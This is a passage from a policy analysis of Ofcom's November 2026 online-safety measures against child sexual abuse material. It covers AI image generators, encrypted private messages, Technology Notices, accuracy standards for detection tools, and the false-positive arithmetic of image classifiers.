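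None of the main measures covers how a company should build the generator or which requests it should refuse. Those decisions still fall under the wider duty to design and run the service to prevent people from encountering CSAM. A network that adds a generator must assess the risk before launch and, if the risk is high, will need to address it. Blocking an illegal request protects the child better than detecting the image afterwards, so it is a pity that Ofcom did not expressly recommend it. A company could follow every measure on uploads and still have a generator that refuses too few illegal requests.

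The November measures impose no requirements on a company whose chatbot makes images for one user at a time and has no search or sharing functions. For now, such a company has to prevent children from accessing any pornography its service produces and avoid committing the new offences. It may also test its models if the government authorises it. A duty to prevent its chatbot from generating CSAM will have to come from regulations under the new power.

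Even those regulations would probably not cover a model that someone downloads and runs on their own computer, because the duties are meant for AI services, which the Act defines as internet services. No company sees the user's prompts, and no platform can check the images unless the user uploads them. The police can prosecute people who create CSAM this way. Once the offence on CSAM tools takes effect, they will also be able to prosecute people who adapt models to produce it.

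## Private messages and encryption

Ofcom's recommendations on hash matching do not cover private messages. Schedule 4 to the Act bars Ofcom from recommending in a Code that services use proactive technology to analyse content that users communicate privately, or its metadata, such as who sent a message and when. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) treats this as an important constraint on the Codes. Ofcom therefore could not have extended the November measures on abuse images to private messages.

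### How the Act separates public from private

The Act does not set a number of people above which a conversation becomes public. Ofcom has to consider how many people in the UK can access the content through the service, any restrictions on who may access it, and how easily people can forward or share it. Having to register or pay does not count as a restriction.

Groups are harder to classify than a picture on an open profile, which is clearly public, or a picture sent to one friend, which is clearly private. A group of 5,000 people that anyone can join through a link is probably public, even if its members think of it as a chat. An invitation-only group of 200 could count as either. The third factor is of limited help because almost every messaging app lets people forward pictures easily, so very little would count as private if Ofcom gave it much weight.

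A chat can also be private without being end-to-end encrypted. Ordinary one-to-one chats on Telegram are private, but Telegram can read them because it holds the keys. The company is free to check these chats for known abuse images if data protection law allows it, but Ofcom can't use a Code to recommend that it does.

### Why a server cannot compare encrypted images

Most services encrypt pictures on their way to the company's servers, where the company decrypts them and can check them against the IWF's list. End-to-end encryption prevents the company from checking pictures on its servers, because only the sender and the recipient can read the message.

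The sender's phone scrambles the picture with a key that the company never has. The server passes on what looks like random data, and the recipient's phone turns it back into a picture. A perceptual hash records a picture's pattern of light and dark, which the scrambled data does not have. Comparing the scrambled files with each other does not help either, because the phone uses fresh keys for new messages and the same picture sent twice produces two unrelated strings.

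Software on the sender's phone could calculate a picture's hash before encryption and check it against a list, a method known as client-side scanning. In TechRadar's *Ofcom wants to double down on file monitoring in 2026*, Robin Wilton of the Internet Society said of Ofcom's 2025 proposals that a service would need a component on the user's device to scan encrypted files. The recipient can also report a picture, since their phone holds a readable copy. This helps a child who receives an abusive message, but offenders who swap images will not report each other.

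The table shows how the legal and technical limits combine. A Technology Notice is an Ofcom order to use or develop detection technology.

| Content | Can a Code recommend scanning it? | Can the company's servers read it? | Can a Technology Notice cover CSEA in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public post on a social network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private message without end-to-end encryption | No | Yes | Yes |
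| Private message with end-to-end encryption | No | No | Yes |
| Post in a large open group with end-to-end encryption | Possibly, if the group counts as public | No | Yes |

In the last case, the law may allow Ofcom to recommend something that is technically very difficult to do. Ofcom must consider technical feasibility when it writes a Code. It told TechRadar that its 2025 proposals "do not recommend services break end-to-end encryption".

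### What the November measures ask of encrypted services

Press reports of the November measures said that encrypted services should check profile pictures, group names and links. Ofcom's summary of its decisions mentions none of these and does not single out encrypted services, so it is safer to rely on the limits in the Act than on the press reports.

Under those limits, an encrypted app that meets the criteria for hash matching should apply it to the images its users share publicly, such as a profile picture that any user can see. WhatsApp has said for years that it checks profile and group photographs for known abuse images, which it can do because it does not encrypt them end to end. Similarly, the existing measure on web addresses covers links in public posts but not links that a user sends to a friend. A group's name is public if strangers can search for the group, even if they can't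 read its messages. The name of a family's private group is probably not covered, whether it is classed as content or metadata.

Other measures on Ofcom's list do not depend on reading messages, so encryption does not excuse a provider from following them. For example, a provider can change an app's default settings to stop strangers from contacting children, and it can act against a user someone has reported.

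The duty in section 10 to prevent people from encountering CSAM has no exception for private messages. Gill Whitehead, who then led Ofcom's online safety work, stressed in November 2023 that encrypted services still had safety duties, according to News 24's *L'arrivée de nouveaux pouvoirs pourrait permettre au Royaume-Uni de bloquer les grandes*, a French version of a *WIRED* article. But no measure in the Codes can involve scanning private messages. An encrypted app that follows the Codes in full therefore gains the safe harbour, however many known abuse images its chats contain. Ofcom needs a Technology Notice to require more of the app.

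### Technology Notices

Section 121 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom order a provider to use accredited technology to find and take down child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content "communicated publicly or privately", or to prevent people from encountering it. Its power over terrorism content covers only public communications. Ofcom can also order a provider to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find suitable technology, but only for CSEA content.

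Suppose Ofcom wanted to give a notice to an encrypted messaging app. It would first have to appoint a "skilled person" to report on whether a notice was justified and what it should require. It would then send the company a warning notice and consider its response. To go further, Ofcom would have to be satisfied that the notice was necessary and proportionate, taking account of:

- the kind of service, its functions and its users;
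- how common the illegal content is on the service and how widely it spreads there;
- the risk of harm to people in the UK and how severe that harm is;
- the systems the company already has for finding and removing the content;
- the skilled person's report.

Before ordering the use of accredited technology, Ofcom must also consider the effect on lawful expression, the risk of breaching privacy law, and any harm to journalism or the confidentiality of journalists' sources. It must consider whether a less intrusive measure would be likely to reduce the content significantly. Ofcom does not have to make these extra checks before ordering the development of technology, but it must respect human rights law in both cases.

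Ofcom will find it hard to establish how common child sexual abuse material is on an encrypted app, because nobody can count the images in its chats. It would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as users' reports and what police find on seized phones. An app that keeps few records and makes reporting difficult could look safer than one that helps its users report.

A notice to use accredited technology can last up to 36 months after the compliance deadline, and applies only to the service as it operates in the UK or affects UK users. Ofcom does not need a judge's approval to issue one, but the company can appeal to the Upper Tribunal.

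Defenders of encryption worry most about a provision in section 125. A notice to use accredited technology is taken to require any changes to the service's design or operation that the technology needs to work effectively. The Act's explanatory notes say that these changes must be proportionate, but a company could not defeat a notice simply by pointing out that it had designed its app to make scanning messages impossible.

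During the Bill's last weeks in Parliament in 2023, ministers promised that Ofcom would require scanning only when it was technically feasible. The Act does not make this a condition for issuing a notice. Ofcom's guidance says it will consider technical feasibility, although the Act does not require this. Ofcom must have regard to the guidance when it decides, but it can also revise the guidance, so the protection for encryption is weaker than the ministers' promise suggested.

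### Standards of accuracy without an accuracy figure

Ofcom can accredit a technology only if it meets minimum standards of accuracy that ministers have approved and published. Ofcom's December 2024 *Technology notices consultation* described two ways of setting them. One was an audit of evidence from the technology's developer. The other added independent performance tests for technologies that passed the audit.

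Ofcom gave ministers its advice on 8 May 2026. It backed the audit and rejected mandatory independent testing for now, citing legal, technical and cost concerns, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). Testing is legally difficult because a realistic test needs a large collection of abuse images, which very few organisations may lawfully hold.

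Ofcom's draft *Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026), published with the advice, shows how the audit would work. It has four principles (technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability), each with several objectives. The developer answers a set of questions on each objective. An answer earns 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if it has notable limitations, and no points if the evidence is missing or appears misleading. The assessor converts the total points to a score out of 100.

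The technology must score at least 80 on the performance metrics objective, 40 on every other objective and 60 on each principle. A developer that gets full marks on a share *s* of the questions and 1 point on each of the rest scores 20 + 80*s*. It would therefore need robust evidence on three-quarters of the questions to score 80, on half to score 60 and on a quarter to score 40.

The draft also requires an overall score of at least 60, calculated as

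0.3T + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.1M,

where the letters stand for the scores on the four principles. This requirement has no effect. The weights add up to 1, so a technology that scores 60 or more on every principle must also score at least 60 overall.

A more serious weakness is that the draft sets no maximum rate of false positives. The developer must measure that rate, along with other suitable measures of performance, and show that the technology can detect the content and suits its intended setting. The scores reflect the quality of this evidence, so two products with very different error rates could both pass if their developers documented them equally well.

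The error rate matters more for private messages than for public posts. If an app's users send 500 million pictures a day and software wrongly flags one in a million, it flags 500 innocent pictures a day. Moderators who check them may see a couple's intimate photographs or a parent's pictures of a child in the bath. If the standards set a maximum error rate, the public would at least know what rate the government was willing to accept, even if people still disagreed about whether it was acceptable.

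Some respondents to the consultation wanted tests closer to real use. Ofcom's *Summary of consultation responses* records that X asked for technologies to be evaluated continuously, including on X itself rather than on a hypothetical service. The National Crime Agency, which leads work against serious and organised crime, said technology must cope with heavy demand and adapt as offenders change their methods. The draft's objectives on reliability and updates cover these points, but again mostly through a review of the developer's evidence. The skilled person's report could examine performance on the service in question, so an individual notice need not rest on the audit alone. Under the draft, accreditation does not endorse a product or establish that using it is lawful.

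Ministers published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. They did not have to follow Ofcom's draft exactly.

Until then Ofcom could not issue a Technology Notice of either kind. Ofcom (2026) described this part of the regime as "not active" in its annual report for 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report* confirms that Ofcom had issued no notices. Ofcom is unlikely to have ordered the use of accredited technology in the three months since September. Ofcom's *Technology accreditation feasibility study report* explains that it first needs an accreditation scheme. It then needs a product that passes, a skilled person's report and a warning notice. An order to develop technology requires the published standards but no accredited product, so it could come sooner.

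### The case for scanning private messages

Child protection groups argue that the present rules protect victims on only some parts of the internet. Once the IWF has listed a picture of a victim's abuse, a file host that checks uploads can block it, but offenders can still send it to each other for years on an encrypted app. The picture is plainly illegal, and no one has a right to share it. A check on the phone for known images could in principle work without revealing anything about pictures that do not match the list.

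The IWF wants Ofcom to make full use of section 121 to compel companies to block the uploading, sharing and storage of abuse images. In its response to the consultation on notices, it also suggested that one notice could require several accredited technologies, and proposed a preliminary stage of accreditation to encourage developers of newer ones. Combining technologies makes sense for victims, because matching images against a list of confirmed abuse images cannot detect newly generated ones. But software that classifies unlisted images would intrude further into private messages than matching does, and it could mistake innocent family photographs for CSAM.

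In February 2026 the NCA and policing leads blamed encryption and generative AI for fuelling a rise in online abuse, and called for tougher action and stronger penalties, according to MLex's *UK Ofcom urged to strengthen enforcement of online safety regime* (2026). Rani Govender of the NSPCC, commenting on an earlier set of Codes in the Morning Star, said encrypted services would still pose an "unacceptable, major risk" to children. Neither statement includes a figure for how much CSAM passes through encrypted apps. Encryption prevents that count, so Ofcom has no firm estimate of what scanning would achieve.

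### The case against scanning on the phone

Security researchers object that users lose the privacy end-to-end encryption promises if their phones check messages before encrypting them. The encryption may still work, but software that the user does not control has already inspected the message. Attackers could try to take over that software or tamper with the list it checks messages against, and a flaw in the software would affect everyone with the app.

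Users also could not check what the list contained, because nobody can publish the pictures behind the hashes. If someone changed the list, a program that looks for abuse images could look for banned political cartoons. In Britain, the Act would prevent Ofcom from using a notice to do this, since its power over private messages covers only CSEA. That safeguard depends on the law, so a government with different laws could use the same software to look for other material.

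Apple's experience supports this argument because the company had wanted to make scanning work. In 2021 it announced what it described as a privacy-preserving tool to detect known CSAM in pictures being uploaded to iCloud. It abandoned the plan in December 2022. News 24 reports that Apple later said scanning private iCloud data would create security risks and could start a slippery slope. Apple had more control over its devices and software than almost any other company that might try to build a safe system, though its withdrawal doesn't prove that nobody can.

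WhatsApp and Signal threatened to leave the UK over the proposed powers. The consultation on Technology Notices drew more than 800 responses, of which 782 came through a campaign for end-to-end encryption run by the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation. Those 782 responses show how well the group can mobilise its supporters, but they are weak evidence of wider public opinion.

The free-speech group Index on Censorship published a legal opinion against the power in November 2022, while the Act was still a Bill. The barristers Matthew Ryder KC and Aidan Wills argued that the notices would amount to state-mandated surveillance of private communications on a very large scale. They noted that the intelligence agencies generally need a judicial commissioner's approval for their most intrusive surveillance, while Ofcom would not need independent authorisation. For this reason, they doubted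 that the power was compatible with the right to privacy.

The Act as passed meets part of that criticism by requiring a skilled person's report, but Ofcom appoints the skilled person, who can only advise. The comparison with the intelligence agencies is also not exact, because a notice makes a company look for illegal images and does not let Ofcom read people's messages. It is closest on the opinion's main point, which is that software would examine the messages of millions of people whom nobody suspects, on a regulator's decision.

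### Whether *Podchasov v Russia* settles the question

In February 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a challenge by Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, to a demand from Russia's security service. The service had demanded technical information from Telegram that would help it decrypt the end-to-end encrypted "secret chats" of several other users suspected of terrorism-related activities. Telegram refused, saying that it could not do this for a few users without weakening encryption for everyone.

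The court found that Russia had violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It objected to a law that made companies store all users' communications and gave the security service access without adequate safeguards. It also held that requiring companies to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate, because this could force them to weaken encryption for all their users. The UK is a party to the Convention. British courts must take the court's rulings into account, and the Human Rights Act makes it unlawful for Ofcom to breach Convention rights.

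The ruling would therefore be a serious obstacle to any notice that made a company keep its users' keys or drop end-to-end encryption. It does not directly decide whether Ofcom can require scanning before encryption. Russia wanted the means to read whole conversations, whereas a check on the phone could work without the keys and report only matches. The Russian system also lacked safeguards that the British one has, such as the warning notice and the proportionality test.

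Opponents can still draw on the court's reasoning. The court was concerned about measures that reduce everyone's security to reach a few suspects, and scanning software would run on every user's phone. If that software created a weakness attackers could exploit, it would be hard to explain why the timing of the scan should matter legally.

The Convention also protects children. In *K.U. v Finland* (2008), the same court found that Finland had failed a 12-year-old boy because its law gave police no way to identify the person who had posted a sexual advertisement about him online. That case helps Ofcom show that protecting children can justify limits on privacy. But it concerned identifying one suspect after a specific offence, which is very different from checking everybody's pictures in advance.

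A court would probably have to decide the issue on the details of a particular notice, some of which are technical. Independent experts could measure how often a system flags innocent pictures, try to tamper with its list, and test whether it sends anything to the company when there is no match. Good results would weaken the security objection, but a system that does badly should be ruled out. This is another reason to regret that the accreditation Ofcom recommended does not require independent testing.

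Testing a system's accuracy can't resolve the disagreement about values. A person may accept that it makes almost no errors and still believe that the state should not have private messages checked without suspicion, just as they might object to a perfectly accurate search of every home. Someone else may think a narrow automatic check is a minor intrusion, justified if it stops strangers from sharing pictures of a child's abuse. Ofcom must weigh these interests when it assesses proportionality, but the Act does not specify how much weight to give either.

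## The November 2026 rule on detecting unknown images

Hash matching cannot find a new image until an analyst has added it to a list. In November 2026 Ofcom recommended for the first time that certain services also look for previously unidentified CSAM images. The usual tool for this is a classifier, which estimates how likely an image is to be CSAM. Classifiers are harder to use safely than hash matching because they can flag a lawful picture that does not resemble any listed image.

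### From assessing tools to using them

Ofcom first proposed a measure of this kind on 30 June 2025, as part of the package announced in *Pushing platforms to go further* (2025). Under the draft, a provider would assess whether proactive technology was available to detect certain kinds of illegal content, whether it was technically feasible to run on the service, and whether it met a set of "proactive technology criteria". If all three conditions were met, the provider should deploy the technology. Open Rights Group's *Ofcom File Scanning* (2025), a briefing that urged people to ask Ofcom for more time to respond, reproduces the wording. It also lists a companion measure, under which providers already using such technology would check it against the same criteria and fix any shortcomings.

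The draft left the assessment to the provider. A company could have studied the market and concluded that no tool was good enough. It might then have gained the Code's safe harbour without detecting any images. Ofcom could have challenged a careless assessment, but only by disputing the merits of software that the company knew better than Ofcom did.

By the end of 2025 Ofcom was already using firmer language. In a bulletin to industry, which Global Dating Insights reposted as *Ofcom online safety bulletin December 2025* (2025), it said services should adopt automated technologies to detect new CSAM "where these are accurate and effective", subject to the outcome of the consultation.

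On 16 November 2026, Ofcom went further by recommending that certain providers "use proactive technology capable of detecting" CSAM images that nobody has previously identified. According to the Society for Computers & Law, Ofcom had considered the consultation responses and wanted to do more than have platforms consider whether automated tools might be appropriate. A provider in scope can therefore no longer follow the Code for CSAM images just by carrying out an assessment. It can still choose another method under the Act, but it would have to show that the method works.

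The measure has its own Code, which applies only to user-to-user services and so excludes search engines. Keeping it separate also helps Ofcom, because either House of Parliament could reject this draft, the most contested part of the package, without blocking the wider use of hash matching.

### Which services and which tools

LBC reported that the measure covers "certain platforms including all file sharing services and the largest social media platforms". The word "including" suggests that the list may be incomplete. "Largest" is also imprecise, but it most likely means platforms with more than 7 million monthly UK users, the threshold Ofcom's Codes normally use for a large service.

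The 2025 proposals extended to smaller services. The Open Rights Group briefing lists large services with a medium or high risk of at least one relevant harm, high-risk services with more than 700,000 monthly UK users, and file-storage and file-sharing services of any size with a high risk of CSAM images. This list seems to combine the scope of several measures, so a close comparison with the November rule would be unreliable. But if the press summary is right, Ofcom has focused the measure on the sites where CSAM is most common and the companies with the most money to deal with it.

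"All" file-sharing services probably means services of any size. Ofcom can't have meant every file on them, because *Codes of practice under section 41*, Schedule 4 to the Act, excludes private communications. A file behind a link that anyone can open is probably public, while a folder that one person shares with a named colleague is probably private.

On its own, the November wording sets a low bar, since a classifier that finds one abuse image in five is "capable" of detecting them, so the detail matters a great deal. Ofcom published a final draft of its guidance on proactive technology on the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications closes consultation on draft guidance on proactive technology measures*. The Act also requires Ofcom to consider whether a kind of technology is accurate, effective and free of bias before recommending it, and lets Ofcom write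 principles into a Code to maintain those qualities.

Ofcom prefers to handle accuracy by listing factors for providers to weigh rather than setting a number, as its existing measure on hash matching shows. The factors include the share of flagged content that turns out to be innocent, how well the company catches such mistakes, and the importance of not sending them to the National Crime Agency (NCA), which receives companies' reports of abuse. This approach works tolerably well for hash matching, where the technology is mature and mistakes are few, but a classifier leaves far more to the provider's judgement.

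Classifiers that companies use under the Code do not need the accreditation that Ofcom is preparing for Technology Notices. These companies will therefore decide for themselves whether a tool is good enough, but Ofcom can question their decision afterwards.

### Ofcom's reasons

One of Ofcom's main arguments, which it had used since the first Codes, was that CSAM is so prevalent on many services that human moderators alone cannot find and remove it fast enough. Ofcom made this argument when it began its enforcement programme on file-sharing sites, which it described as particularly susceptible. In November it again cited the scale of the problem, along with its effect on victims and the contribution of AI, according to LBC.

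AI strengthens the argument for detecting unknown images because it adds to the images that no list contains. An even better reason, unrelated to AI, is that a new photograph may show a child who is being abused now and whom nobody is looking for, whereas a known image usually records abuse that police have already investigated or at least seen. If a classifier finds the new photograph, police may be able to identify the child, so one such find can be worth more than blocking thousands of copies of known images.

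### How a classifier works

Developers train a classifier on images that people have labelled as CSAM or lawful. The classifier is a model with millions of adjustable numbers, and it gives each image a score between 0 and 1. Software compares the score with the label and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the score closer to the label. After many rounds, the model gives high scores to most of the abuse images and low scores to most of the others. The developers then test it on images they kept out of the training, because a model can do well on images it was trained on and badly on new ones.

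Copying an abuse image is a crime in Britain, with a defence for people who need to do it to prevent, detect or investigate crime. An ordinary software company cannot download a collection and train a detection model on it. It has to work with a body that is legally allowed to hold the material. The developer can, for example, send its software to that body and receive only the trained model back, so that the images never leave.

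Some developers avoid the problem by combining two models that they can train on lawful pictures, one that recognises nudity or sexual activity and another that estimates age. An image goes to a moderator if the first model detects nudity or sexual activity and the second estimates that the person shown is a child. This method can wrongly flag sexual images of adults who look young and parents' photographs of their children in the bath.

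Neither kind of model needs to determine whether an image is a photograph or computer-generated. But a classifier trained only on photographs may do worse on generated images if they differ in ways that affect its score. Its developers have to test for this, and retest as image generators change.

The company then chooses a threshold. Images that score above it go to a moderator, who decides whether they are illegal, and the rest go through. A lower threshold catches more abuse images but also flags more innocent ones. Because the score depends on the examples used in training, a score of 0.95 does not mean the picture has a 95% chance of being illegal.

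### Why rare images produce many false alarms

Three measures describe how well a classifier works at a given threshold.

- *Recall* is the share of all illegal images that it flags.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of all lawful images that it wrongly flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged images that are in fact illegal.

The first two describe the classifier on a given kind of material. Precision also depends on how common illegal images are. If *p* is the share of uploads that are illegal, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

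precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose users of a large social network upload 100 million pictures, of which 100 are illegal. A classifier with a recall of 90% would flag 90 of the 100 illegal pictures. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it would also wrongly flag about 100,000 lawful ones. Only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct, even though the classifier is right about 99.9% of lawful pictures.

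The table compares this network with an imaginary file host where illegal images are a thousand times more common.

| Service | Illegal uploads | False positive rate | True finds | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social network, 100 million uploads | 100 | 0.1% | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Social network, 100 million uploads | 100 | 0.001% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| File host, 1 million uploads | 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |
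| File host, 1 million uploads | 1,000 | 0.001% | 900 | about 10 | 99% |

The same software is quite reliable on the file host but nearly useless on the network without human review. This is a strong argument for including file-sharing services and a reason for care with the largest platforms. On the network, even the better classifier produces eleven false alarms for every correct detection. For half of its flags to be correct, its false positive rate would have to fall to just under one in a million.

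Raising a classifier's threshold reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more abuse images. The table's two false positive rates, both at 90% recall, come from different classifiers. If a company used the weaker one and raised its threshold to reach a false positive rate of 0.001%, recall would fall too, perhaps to 60%. At that recall, it would have 1,000 false alarms instead of 100,000, but would miss 40 abuse images instead of ten.

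Real services will differ from these examples. Nobody knows how many unknown abuse images users upload, so a company can only estimate *p* from what it finds. Mistakes also cluster around certain pictures, such as beach photographs, medical images and lawful pornography with young-looking adults, so a pornography site has to expect a much higher false positive rate than a site for sharing recipes. A company can improve on the examples by using more information than the picture itself. For example, a flagged image from an account that somebody has already reported deserves a moderator's attention sooner than one from an account with ten years of holiday photographs.

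### What the published figures are worth

Neither Ofcom's summary of its decisions nor the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's press release gives an accuracy figure for any classifier. In that press release, Hannah Swirsky of the IWF welcomed the duty to deal with unknown material but cited no tests of the tools.

The best-known figures are older and come from a developer. In 2022 the European Commission reported that a classifier made by Thorn, an American child protection charity, could run at 99.9% precision while finding 80% of the CSAM in a test set. Critics and supporters of scanning have both quoted the precision figure, which is easy to misread because it depends on the proportion of abuse images in the test set.

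Suppose the set had 10,000 abuse images and 10,000 lawful ones. The classifier would find 8,000 of the abuse images and wrongly flag eight of the lawful ones, a false positive rate of 0.08%. On the social network with 100 million uploads, the same software would find 80 abuse images and raise about 80,000 false alarms, so its precision would drop from 99.9% to 0.1%. A precision figure is of little use to a company that doesn't know what was in the test set.

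Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 206,000 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and found that nearly half described nothing criminal under German law. The figure is not an error rate for any tool, because the reports came from users and hash matching as well as classifiers, and German and American law differ. But it shows that companies pass on many lawful pictures and messages under existing systems.

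There is less public evidence for AI-generated images. Some of it concerns whether software can tell that an image is AI-generated, but a platform needs to know whether a classifier can recognise abuse in a generated image. In 2025 American investigators hired the company Hive to try out software that separates AI-generated abuse images from photographs, to help them concentrate on real children. They cited a University of Chicago study in which Hive's tool recognised AI-generated art better than four others. That study tested the tools on paintings and illustrations.

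Testing a classifier independently is legally difficult only when the test needs illegal images, as a test of recall does. Anyone with access to the classifier could measure its false positive rate using only lawful pictures. If it flagged none of 300,000 lawful pictures typical of a service, testers could be about 95% confident that its false positive rate on that service was below one in 100,000.

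A body that is allowed to hold AI-generated images could also measure recall on them. The IWF confirmed 4,586 AI-generated still images in 2025. If these were a random sample, a test on all of them would measure a recall of around 90% to within about one percentage point. The true uncertainty would be larger because the sample is not random and many of the images belong to sets showing the same child. Providers would still learn far more from such a test than from a developer's brochure. Ofcom should ask for both measurements before it judges how well companies follow the Code, and it should publish them.

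### From a flag to the National Crime Agency

Suppose a user uploads a newly generated abuse image to a public folder on a file host. The software compares its hash with the list of known images and finds no match. The classifier then gives it a high score, and a moderator reviews it. If the moderator concludes that it is illegal, the host must take it down swiftly. The host may also pass the image to a body that keeps a hash list, so one detection can protect the person in the picture on many sites.

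Since 7 April 2026, as Ofcom told industry in March, providers have had to report to the NCA the CSEA content they detect. A UK provider must report all such content on its service, while a foreign provider must report content that it has evidence is linked to the UK, for example because the suspect or the child is there. A company that already reports the content to a foreign body such as NCMEC does not have to report it again to the NCA. Ofcom's *File-storage and file-sharing* confirms that suspected cases with a link to the UK will continue to reach UK law enforcement through such channels.

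The duty to report begins when a provider becomes aware of the content, whether through its own systems or because someone alerts it. The duty does not require providers to search, so until now a company that did not search had little to report beyond what its users complained about. The unknown-image measure requires the services it covers to search for such images, and may produce many more reports about images that police have never seen.

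A classifier's score will often be too weak to give a provider the "reasonable grounds" it needs to treat an image as illegal. On the social network in the first row of the table, more than 99.9% of the flagged pictures are lawful, so a flag alone can hardly be reasonable grounds there, though it might be on the file host in the last row. The same score can therefore meet the legal test on one service but not on another. This is sensible, but it requires a company to know its own error rates.

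Human review helps only if it is accurate. If moderators wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms in the first row, the company will report about 1,000 innocent pictures along with the 90 illegal ones. With the better classifier, it would report ten innocent pictures. Moderators who see hundreds of harmless pictures for every illegal one may stop paying attention, or confirm alarms too quickly because the software's flag has already made them suspicious.

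More reports do not always help the police, as Amazon's million unusable reports to NCMEC show. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give the NCA materially false information, but this does not cover a moderator's honest mistake.

### Wrongful accusation and the monitoring of lawful pictures

The best-known mistake by a classifier began in San Francisco in 2021, when a father photographed his small son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photographs after his phone backed them up. Google closed his account, and he lost his email, his contacts and years of family pictures. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that the police had investigated and cleared him, but that Google still refused to restore the account. A human moderator had reviewed the pictures but did not prevent the error.

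The new measure would not cover his pictures because he had not shared them publicly, but his case shows how serious the consequences of one wrong decision can be, and how little a company may care about correcting it. Under Ofcom's new rules, a confirmed image should also lead to a ban, so the quality of the review and of the complaints process now matters more.

Privacy groups object to the monitoring itself as well as to its mistakes. In the social network example, 999,999 of every million pictures the classifier examines are lawful. The Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025) points out that the EU's Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing general monitoring obligations on platforms, and that the British Act's preventive duties are exactly such obligations. A European company that runs a file-sharing site may therefore have to monitor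 British users in a way that no EU country could require.

Ofcom told TechRadar in 2025 that its measures don't apply to private communications. This addresses the worst fear, that software will read people's messages, but not the objection to checking lawful public posts. A better reply to that objection is that people who post a picture publicly have already accepted that strangers will look at it, and that a brief automated check adds little intrusion if it leaves no record and leads to no action. If it does lead to action, the intrusion is considerable, and whether the check is justified depends on its error rate.

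The title of the Society for Computers & Law article asks whether Ofcom's proposals were "principles-based or vague". Vagueness matters legally because, under the European Convention on Human Rights, a restriction on free expression must be "prescribed by law", which means that people must be able to foresee roughly how it will apply to them. If each provider chooses its own balance between recall and precision, two sites may treat users who post the same lawful picture quite differently, and neither user could have predicted it. Directing providers to use a tool makes it clear that they must act, but leaves the more important question of how many innocent people they may flag unresolved.

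Ofcom could reduce the problem by setting a minimum precision before human review, or a maximum share of wrong reports after it. Either would make more sense than a single maximum false positive rate, which would suit some services badly, as the table shows.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) also responded to the consultation (ICO, *Ofcom's consultation on additional safety measures*). Its 2024 guidance on content moderation already applies to classifiers. Under it, companies should use no more personal data than they need, keep what they record about people accurate, and take particular care with decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. An automatic ban or report to the police would be such a decision. Data protection law, like the arithmetic, therefore supports having a person check a flagged image before anyone is accused. The Act also requires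 providers to explain in their terms of service what proactive technology they use, when they use it and how it works.

Another objection is that Ofcom relies too much on technology. In a response to Ofcom's work plan, the Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR, 2026), a British think tank, argued that current policy leaves providers with considerable power over solutions and does little about the business models that cause harm. It also criticised the assumption that innovation can overcome any practical or economic constraint on what policymakers ask for. This last criticism applies well to the 2025 draft, in which Ofcom proposed criteria for tools and left companies to find out whether any tool met them. It applies less well to the November measure, because Ofcom limited it to the one kind of content for which large platforms have used classifiers for years.

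### What it may cost

Ofcom did not give a cost for the measure in its announcement. Most of the running cost is likely to be staff, and the earlier example gives a rough idea of how many would be needed. If a moderator needs 30 seconds for each flagged picture, 100,000 false alarms take about 833 hours to review. That is a day's work for 119 people, each reviewing for seven hours. A thousand false alarms take just over eight hours. A better classifier therefore pays for itself quickly on a big service, even if the licence is expensive.

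The largest platforms can afford either hash matching or a classifier. A small file host has fewer uploads and so fewer false alarms, but it has nobody to review them at night and no engineers to test a model. It can use the same hash list as every other site, because a match means much the same thing everywhere, but it has to use its own uploads to choose a classifier's threshold. The measure is therefore harder for small companies to carry out than hash matching.

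Ofcom can defend including small file hosts because abuse images are most common, and classifiers most precise, on these services. Including a small host is hardest to defend when it stores mainly business documents and has little CSAM, because it would pay for the tool and find almost nothing. This host may be exempt if the final criteria take account of risk, as the 2025 proposals did. If the rule covers "all file-sharing services", as the wording suggests, the host would have to show that a cheaper method protects users equally well.

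### Grooming, fraud and suicide content in 2027

Earlier in 2026 Ofcom said it would publish decisions by the autumn on the 2025 proposals for suicide and self-harm content. In the autumn it decided only on abuse images and postponed the rest, including grooming and fraud. Ofcom will consult in spring 2027 on proposals that services use technology capable of detecting "a broader range of harms". LBC reported that Ofcom wants to direct platforms to the specific forms of technology it considers "most effective", so it may name kinds of tool instead of continuing to leave the choice to providers.

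The other harms are harder for software to recognise. A moderator can usually judge an abuse image from the picture alone, but whether a post about suicide encourages it or offers support may depend on one sentence or on the replies. Fraudsters write advertisements that resemble honest ones. Grooming develops over many messages, most of them private. A Code could cover an adult's public comments under a child's video, but not the private conversation that follows.

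Ofcom is dealing with paid advertising separately. It planned to consult in autumn 2026 on using proactive technology against fraudulent advertisements, after setting out its general approach in the November statement. Much of that approach is now delayed until the spring.

The earliest the November measures could take effect is about 19 months after the June 2025 proposals. If the next package takes as long, services will not have to follow it until late 2028.

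## Banning users and protecting children's accounts

Ofcom's November package also deals with the people who share abuse images and with how strangers reach children, because removing an image does not stop the uploader from posting another and comes too late to prevent the abuse it shows.

### Bans for sharing abuse content

Ofcom recommends that "certain service providers" ban users who generate, share or upload CSEA content. This covers more than images, so an adult who sends a child a sexual message can lose their account even if neither of them sends a picture.

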